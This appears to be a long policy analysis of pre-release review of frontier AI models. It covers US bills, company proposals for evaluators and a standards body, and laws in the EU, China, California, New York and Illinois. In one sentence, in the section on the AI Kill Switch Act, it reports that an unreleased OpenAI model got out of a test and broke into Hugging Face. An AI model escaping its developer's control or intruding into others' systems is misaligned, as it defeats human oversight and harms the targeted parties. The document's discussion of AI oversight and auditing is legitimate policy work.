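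Company staff do most of the checking and make all the release decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide, and a safety committee of the board can delay a launch. These people see far more than any outsider and can act within hours. But refusing a release costs their company money, and outsiders can rarely tell how close a decision was.

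Enforcement is the weakest part. If a company breaks its own policy, the main penalty is usually bad publicity, although some recent laws add fines. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*, the US government temporarily halted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but it used an export ban, a tool for regulating foreign trade.

### What happens when a review runs late

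*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Under the blueprint, an evaluator examines a model before release but can't block it, so the developer doesn't need a right of appeal. If the evaluator misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead with the release.

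The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the reviewer more power. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to show their models to the National Security Agency, which would have 30 days to examine them and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. Here too, the developer could release the model if the government didn't finish in time.

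This default protects developers from an agency that stalls or lacks staff. It also lets more models through when the agency is overloaded, and a developer may gain by submitting material late or incomplete.

American drug law used to work in a similar way. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was still blocking the drug in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects. The next year Congress changed the law so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it.

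Kelsey could do this because the law let her reject an incomplete application. An AI law with a similar default would be much safer if the review period started only when the reviewer had everything it needed. A reviewer could abuse that power by repeatedly calling an application incomplete, causing the endless delay that the deadline is supposed to prevent. One compromise would be to let a developer ask a judge whether its application is complete.

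### Stopping a model by order

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create a market of licensed private reviewers called independent verification organizations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer would have to hire one if, over the past three years, it had taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The reviewer could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

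This test has no fixed limit on risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it were ten times as dangerous as a less useful one. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers to the probability and size of both the benefits and the risks but gives no method for weighing, for example, faster medical research against a chance of mass deaths.

If a verifier finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. After that, the developer can go to a federal court in Washington. Defying an order could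 cost the developer $10 million a day.

The bill does not require developers to wait for the verifier's opinion before releasing a model, though. The developer has to publish a report on the model by the time of release, while the verifier's assessment is continuous. A verifier might also conclude that the safeguards are inadequate without finding that a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers and strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

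The size of this gap depends on an odd definition. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of serious harm. The literal reading covers any such risk that exists today, even if an attack is years away, and would give the Secretary broad power over risky models. The ordinary sense of "imminent" requires the harm itself to be close, which would confine that power to emergencies. A court would probably have to decide which reading applies.

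Anthropic's position has narrowed. In its Advanced AI Framework of June, Anthropic (2026) offered lawmakers several ways to block or deter unsafe models. An agency could act if a developer hadn't published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Under one option, the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of the risk, which would make the evaluator's report decisive.

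In the autumn, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

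On this account, denying an evaluator enough time is no longer a reason to block a model. This matters because a rule about access is easy to enforce, since a judge can tell whether an evaluator had the model for three days or thirty. It would be much harder for a judge to decide whether the model makes a billion-dollar cyberattack likely.

Under both bills, the government has to prove the danger. Suppose a model may help beginners make a known pathogen and an expert can defeat its filters in seven hours, but nobody knows how many people will try or how likely they are to succeed. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove that the risk was acceptable, but it stays on sale because the government has to prove that the risk is serious and imminent. Most evidence about frontier models is similarly uncertain, so the burden of proof could decide more releases than the exact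 size of the harm threshold.

An older bill goes further than these on testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This would make participation in federal testing a condition of release, but it wouldn't require models to pass. The department would still have to propose a permanent system to Congress.

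The table compares four of the proposals.

| Proposal | Compulsory? | Who pays the reviewer | Time for review | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | Yes, for the largest developers | Possibly the government or a pooled fund | Regular reviews, not tied to each release | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Hassabis's standards body | At first no, later yes | AI developers | Up to 30 days before release | The body, once passing is compulsory |
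| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, for the very largest developers | The developer under review | Continuous; 72 hours to refer an imminent risk | The Secretary of Commerce, for a limited time |
| American AI Security Act | Yes | The government | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The government, if it meets the deadline |

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them (quoted in Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). The pressure comes partly from the need for access, so it could affect even an evaluator that charged nothing.

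Companies can also shop around. As an invented example, suppose there are five evaluators, and each has a 40% chance of finding a borderline model acceptable. If a company picks one at random, it has a 40% chance of a favourable report. If it can sound out all five first, the chance that at least one is favourable is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Every evaluator could be honest and the company would still almost always get the answer it wanted. (This assumes that the evaluators judge independently. If they all use the same methods, shopping around gains less.)

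Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators on their rigour and randomly assign the best ones, especially in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that the industry could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on one customer. According to Jefferson Public Radio, a panel that advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly recommended on 18 November that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence, and consider assigning auditors itself.

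The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its verifier, but under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer hadn't carried out.

This is a good incentive to report problems, but it has two weaknesses. A nervous verifier could protect itself by recommending dozens of fixes for every model, which would make the important ones harder to spot. And the penalty may come too late to influence anyone if officials notice bad safeguards only after a disaster. If a lax verifier approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Officials would need skilled staff of their own to recheck a sample of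 the verifiers' work.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies as part of his call to slow development. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this on its own and that Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a model months before release, watch how employees use it, and notice when a team drops an inconvenient test.

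Evaluators embedded in an AI company may start to adopt the views of the staff they judge. Partly for this reason, US nuclear regulators rotate the inspectors they keep at power plants between sites. If embedded evaluators report only to the company's management, the evidence improves, but management still decides whether to release the model.

The White House Accord is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which may well help the companies find more of their own mistakes. The Associated Press described it as self-policing.

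### The industry's standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the US government and funded by AI companies. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that most of its board would be independent technical experts, and that it would test models for cyber, biological and deception risks. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and open-weight models too, but not start-ups or academic systems.

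The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed the plan. Amodei liked the direction but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that certifies aircraft. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be prestigious because it would mark a company as a leading developer. The prestige may attract some companies, but a company that expected to fail would have little reason to volunteer. ITPro doubted that Chinese developers would submit to an American body, since the only incentive Hassabis offered them was access to the US market.

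The plan was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry funds to police brokers. FINRA works because it has legal backing. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves its rules. FINRA can expel members, who can appeal to the Commission and then to the courts.

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). But on 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without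 government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

A Chinese account of the same report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, explains the change. It says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

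The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. 李 adds that the planners didn't expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The planners hadn't yet contacted some of the candidates.

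The companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December. Even if they do, a member that fails a test could resign, unless the members sign binding contracts. An agreement among competitors to hold back products might also raise antitrust problems, which Congress could remove by law. Without such a law, the body would probably be most useful for writing common tests and pass marks, since nobody has agreed on these and a future regulator could adopt them.

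### Where the bills stood in December

Congress had not enacted any of these bills by the start of December. In September, Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might be ready for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By the start of December, the FRONTIER Act had four more sponsors from both parties, listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), but it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

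The authors had already revised their ideas once. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that the auditing rules in their June draft met some resistance from the industry. Some safety advocates disliked how much state law the draft would override. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the draft but called the July version the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Her statement in Capitol Releases praised the July version for its auditing rules and for overriding less state law.

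After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't signed on to the changes. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted a week later that no bill text had followed.

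As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new outside auditing duties on developers, which could rule out much of what Newsom's panel proposed for California. Trahan's rewrite would let California go further than the federal law. The panel also recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on shutdown powers, and that legislators could introduce bills from 7 December.

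Representative Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass a different shutdown law before the session ends. His AI Kill Switch Act, introduced with Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but it doesn't provide for any review before a model's release. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents in structured tests. It might therefore not have covered a breach that happened days before the bill, when an unreleased OpenAI model got out of a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing and audits.

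Any bill that doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires and has to be reintroduced. The new Congress will be friendlier, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump can veto what Congress passes. By Lau and colleagues' seat counts, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override.

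### Drug and aircraft approval

The FDA is a useful comparison because it divides the four jobs clearly. The drug company runs the trials and pays for them. The agency checks the data and the reasoning, then decides whether to approve the drug. If the company sells the drug without approval, the agency can go to court. The company's interest in the result matters less because the FDA can comment on the trial design in advance, inspect the trial sites and reanalyse the results itself. A government AI reviewer could likewise leave most of the testing to developers if it could see the raw records and repeat some of the tests.

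Other parts of the comparison with drug approval fit less well. Before a drug trial starts, the company and the agency can usually agree on what result would count as success, but no such agreement exists for frontier models. Developers also keep changing their models after release, while a drug stays the same after approval. And models, unlike drugs, have adversaries who spend months looking for ways to make them harmful. A reviewer of AI models would therefore have to approve a range of permitted changes as well as the model itself, and review the model again whenever someone broke its safeguards.

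Speed is the most obvious difference. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, not counting the trials. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months. Ten-month reviews would therefore change the industry completely, and people who want AI development to slow down may welcome that. But the public would wait longer for any benefits, including better defences against cyberattacks.

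Aircraft certification is closer to what Amodei wanted. A manufacturer can't put a new airliner design into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it, and the FAA can withhold certification without first persuading a judge. In this respect, Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the comparison suggests.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. Boeing staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and the FAA didn't fully understand how the final version worked. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress tightened the rules in 2020 but kept delegation because the agency couldn't do without it.

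Flying remained very safe overall, so delegation doesn't always fail, but the regulator needs enough expertise to notice when the company's account is incomplete. The same applies to private verifiers and embedded evaluators, which is a reason not to rely on them until the government has built a team that can check their work. Anthropic seems to recognise this when it says that government evaluators would ideally be able to do the whole job.

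### Politics, delay, competitors and staff

Critics of any power to block releases worry about who will use it. A president could hold up a model because its developer had criticised him, or clear a friendly company's model too quickly. The Fable 5 suspension made this concern harder to dismiss, whatever the reasons for that decision. TechCentral reports a related criticism of Hassabis's plan, that Washington would keep its power to block models and gain a smoother way to use it.

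The bills address this with time limits, written reasons, hearings and courts. The FRONTIER Act would also be the only federal route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an administration could still claim to be acting for another reason, such as trade policy. According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses verifiers, so a politically minded Secretary could influence the reviews well before any order reached a court. A commission whose members serve fixed terms would be harder to control but slower to set up.

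Review takes time, and developers fear falling behind. UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that pace, a 30-day review corresponds to roughly a 15% difference in task length, which is noticeable but not enormous. If every developer faces the same review, their order also doesn't change, so the main concern is foreign competitors that face no review. Hassabis's plan would keep models that skipped the review out of the US market, though it's unclear whether anyone could enforce that for open-weight models.

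Large companies may benefit from safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but adds that they face a threat from cheaper competitors. The article cites Mozilla's estimate that the best open-weight models are only a little over four months behind. The size thresholds partly address this objection, since a developer that has spent $9 billion in three years wouldn't need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. But the thresholds would also exempt a smaller company that builds an equally dangerous model cheaply, and Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be necessary.

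The industry body is more open to this criticism, since three leading companies would design the tests that decide which rivals must take part. The same commercial interest could lead them to propose weak limits on themselves. Lawmakers should probably judge each proposal by who could block the release of the proposing company's own next model, and OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give the evaluator that power.

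The shortage of reviewers may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. MeriTalk reports Gottheimer's argument that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But the government has little capacity either. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, so CAISI's $15 million would cover the fees for fewer than four applications.

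CAISI would be easier to fund than to staff. Fees on a handful of companies that spend billions could multiply its budget many times over, but finding qualified evaluators would take longer. The experts who can judge a frontier model's safety mostly work for the companies or could earn far more there, and some who left to become evaluators would hope to return. Anthropic suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs with developers, but a long one would also discourage people from becoming evaluators.

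## What does the law require before a model is released?

A law can require a developer to publish information, test its model, or get permission before release. A company that only has to publish information can in principle release a model it knows to be dangerous, as long as it describes the danger honestly. Required testing produces evidence but leaves the release decision to the company. An official can refuse a release only if the developer needs permission.

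American state laws mostly require publication, EU law also requires tests, and China comes closest to requiring permission.

| Jurisdiction | What the developer must do before release | Kind of duty | Can an authority stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks | Test | Nobody has to approve it, but the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
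| China | Pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, if the public will use the service | Permission, in practice | Yes |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Publish | No |
| New York, from 2027 | The same, and register with the state | Publish | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Publish a report on the model; a framework and yearly audits follow in 2028 | Publish | No |
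| US federal government | Nothing compulsory; developers may offer up to 30 days' access | None | Not under Executive Order 14409 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | None | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a model months before customers do.

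Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document those tests. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, including those that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

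The article sets no pass mark for the tests and doesn't specify when they must take place. A recital (an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law) calls for evaluation especially before a model first goes on the market. The Code is clearer, since it requires a full assessment before release.

For the first year the Commission couldn't enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can also request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

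But developers don't have to wait for the Commission before releasing a model. To stop a release in advance, officials would need strong evidence before the launch, and the Code allows the full evidence to arrive up to three weeks after it. The Commission will therefore mostly apply its power to models that people are already using. This may be tolerable when the developer runs the model as a service and can switch it off, but not when the developer has published the weights.

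### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, interprets this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The procedure is officially a filing, but it works much like a licence because a provider can't lawfully launch a covered service until the regulator has accepted the filing. The regulator can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

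Unlike the European and American laws, the Chinese system sets numerical pass marks. They are in the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and was developed from a 2024 technical document. The provider must assemble at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Two further tests, each using at least 300 questions, measure refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a sample that it should refuse, and no more than 5% in a sample that it should answer.

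Testing for both too little and too much refusal catches models that block everything, and reviewers know beforehand what counts as a failure. But the pass marks would be far too low for dangerous capabilities. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions would pass. That may be adequate for offensive text, but it would be useless for weapons, where an attacker may need only one reliable way past the safeguards.

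The standard is mostly about content. Its list of 31 risks starts with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and goes on to discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of people's rights. The 2024 document also called for providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help make biological or chemical weapons. It set no pass marks for these abilities, so a model could meet every numerical requirement in the standard and still be able to take over a company network.

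China's rules show that a government can make developers wait for approval without stopping its AI industry. They are much weaker evidence that officials can judge catastrophic risk, because the regulator has mainly judged other things. The rules also don't cover research and development that doesn't lead to a public service there, so a company may use a model internally without this approval.

### Why California's first attempt failed

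In 2024, California came close to banning the release of dangerous AI models. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

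Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he feared this would give the public a false sense of security. The bill also didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and he thought it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He accepted that California might have to act before Congress did, but wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI was developing.

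A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so his objection to size thresholds, though reasonable, can't be the whole explanation. The more important difference is that the new law required much less of the companies above the threshold.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to design a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener's next bill followed many of their recommendations. Another analysis by the committee describes a draft that still required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could be trained, but the final version dropped this requirement. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" for some AI systems, which the law also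 omits.

### SB 53: publish a framework, then follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties are for "large" developers, whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of these:

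- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The framework has to cover the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and how it reviews these when deciding whether to release a model. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each. The law doesn't prescribe a test, a minimum level of safety or a limit on risk.

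Before or when it releases a model, the developer must also publish a report on it. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as release, but giving it to a small group of customers normally does, so in a staged release the report is probably due at the first stage.

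The law lets developers ignore the danger from information that people can already get elsewhere in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse its model's help with a weapon by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives similar help.

Second, a large developer must comply with its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold and the company releases one anyway, it has broken the law. This gives legal force to the kind of promises that companies made voluntarily in Seoul, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The text doesn't explicitly require the developer to publish the change before releasing a model that the old version prohibited.

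Only California's attorney general can sue under the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Smaller developers that must publish a basic report face no fine under the act for failing to do so, because the penalty section mentions only large developers. The act gives no official the power to delay or block a release.

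Still, a publication duty can help even when nobody can act on it immediately. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describe the problem that SB 53 tries to solve. If governments regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait for better evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. The law leaves the methods to the companies, which have most of the expertise, and uses their disclosures to gather evidence for later rules. (One of the study's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

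This seems a fair defence of SB 53 as a first step, but the law's "verify" half is much less developed than its "trust" half. A developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can be fined, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But officials would have to find out that the statement was false, and a published summary rarely contains enough detail for that. Developers can also black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. They must keep the full version for five years, but this will help an investigation after something has gone wrong more than a review before release. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build its capacity to evaluate models.

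The legislature seems to have expected to return to the subject. It wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and it required the state's technology department to recommend every year whether to change the definitions, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027.

### New York removed its release ban

New York initially went further than California, but later reversed that decision. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, DLA Piper lawyer Michael Atleson called the duty to put safeguards in place before release "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

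The ban did not survive. Hochul had signed on condition that legislators amend the act, and the amended version became law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions:

| | Original act | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Highest penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
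| Highest penalty, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Cheaper models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered only above 10^26 operations |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a larger one, which can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Without that rule, a company could distil a capable model that the act would not cover, however dangerous it was.

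Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her objection had merit, because developers would have to guess what a court would later consider an "unreasonable risk". Legislators could have made the ban more specific, for instance by listing dangerous abilities and the safeguards each requires, but they instead removed it and copied most of California's text.

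The original act was written to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the signing to 19 December, which would put the effective date at 19 March. New York may therefore have had a ban on unreasonably risky releases, at least formally, for eight days.

The final text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model by the time of release. Much like a licence requirement, the New York law also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs.

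This is a form of registration. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and people whom officials can contact, but contains no information about whether a model is safe. The act gives the regulator no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, while the smallest company in this class takes in about $1.4 million a day.

The most promising part of the scheme may be the new office that will run it, inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements, a power California's law does not provide. It could, for example, require developers to send it their frameworks directly. It would be much harder for the office to use its power over reporting to withhold permission for a release, especially since the legislature has just removed a release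 ban.

### Illinois adds an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) mostly follows California's wording. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an auditor until 2028, two years before audits would have started under California's abandoned draft.

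The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and may see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

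These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, although a company could still look for a lenient auditor. A bigger limitation is that a company could follow a weak framework perfectly and get a clean report. The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including its own framework, and how good its internal controls are.

The audit also isn't tied to any release. If a developer releases models throughout the year and has one audit at the end, customers will have used a typical model for about six months before an auditor looks at how the company handled it. The audit can't delay the current release, but it may well improve the next one, because staff who expect an auditor keep better records and take fewer shortcuts.

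Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the Illinois act's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with outside reviewers of AI, but neither, in its 2025 form, would have made a developer wait for a certificate before releasing a model. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence in court against claims for injury or property damage caused by their models. This could attract companies that fear lawsuits, but it would also weaken victims' cases if a certifier was careless. AB 1405, by Assemblymember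 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them.

### Executive Order 14409

No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model before release. The closest thing to a federal procedure is entirely voluntary. It is in the order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order's opening section includes a promise not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

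Government agencies first develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days. It can also work with officials to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early and can use it to strengthen their defences.

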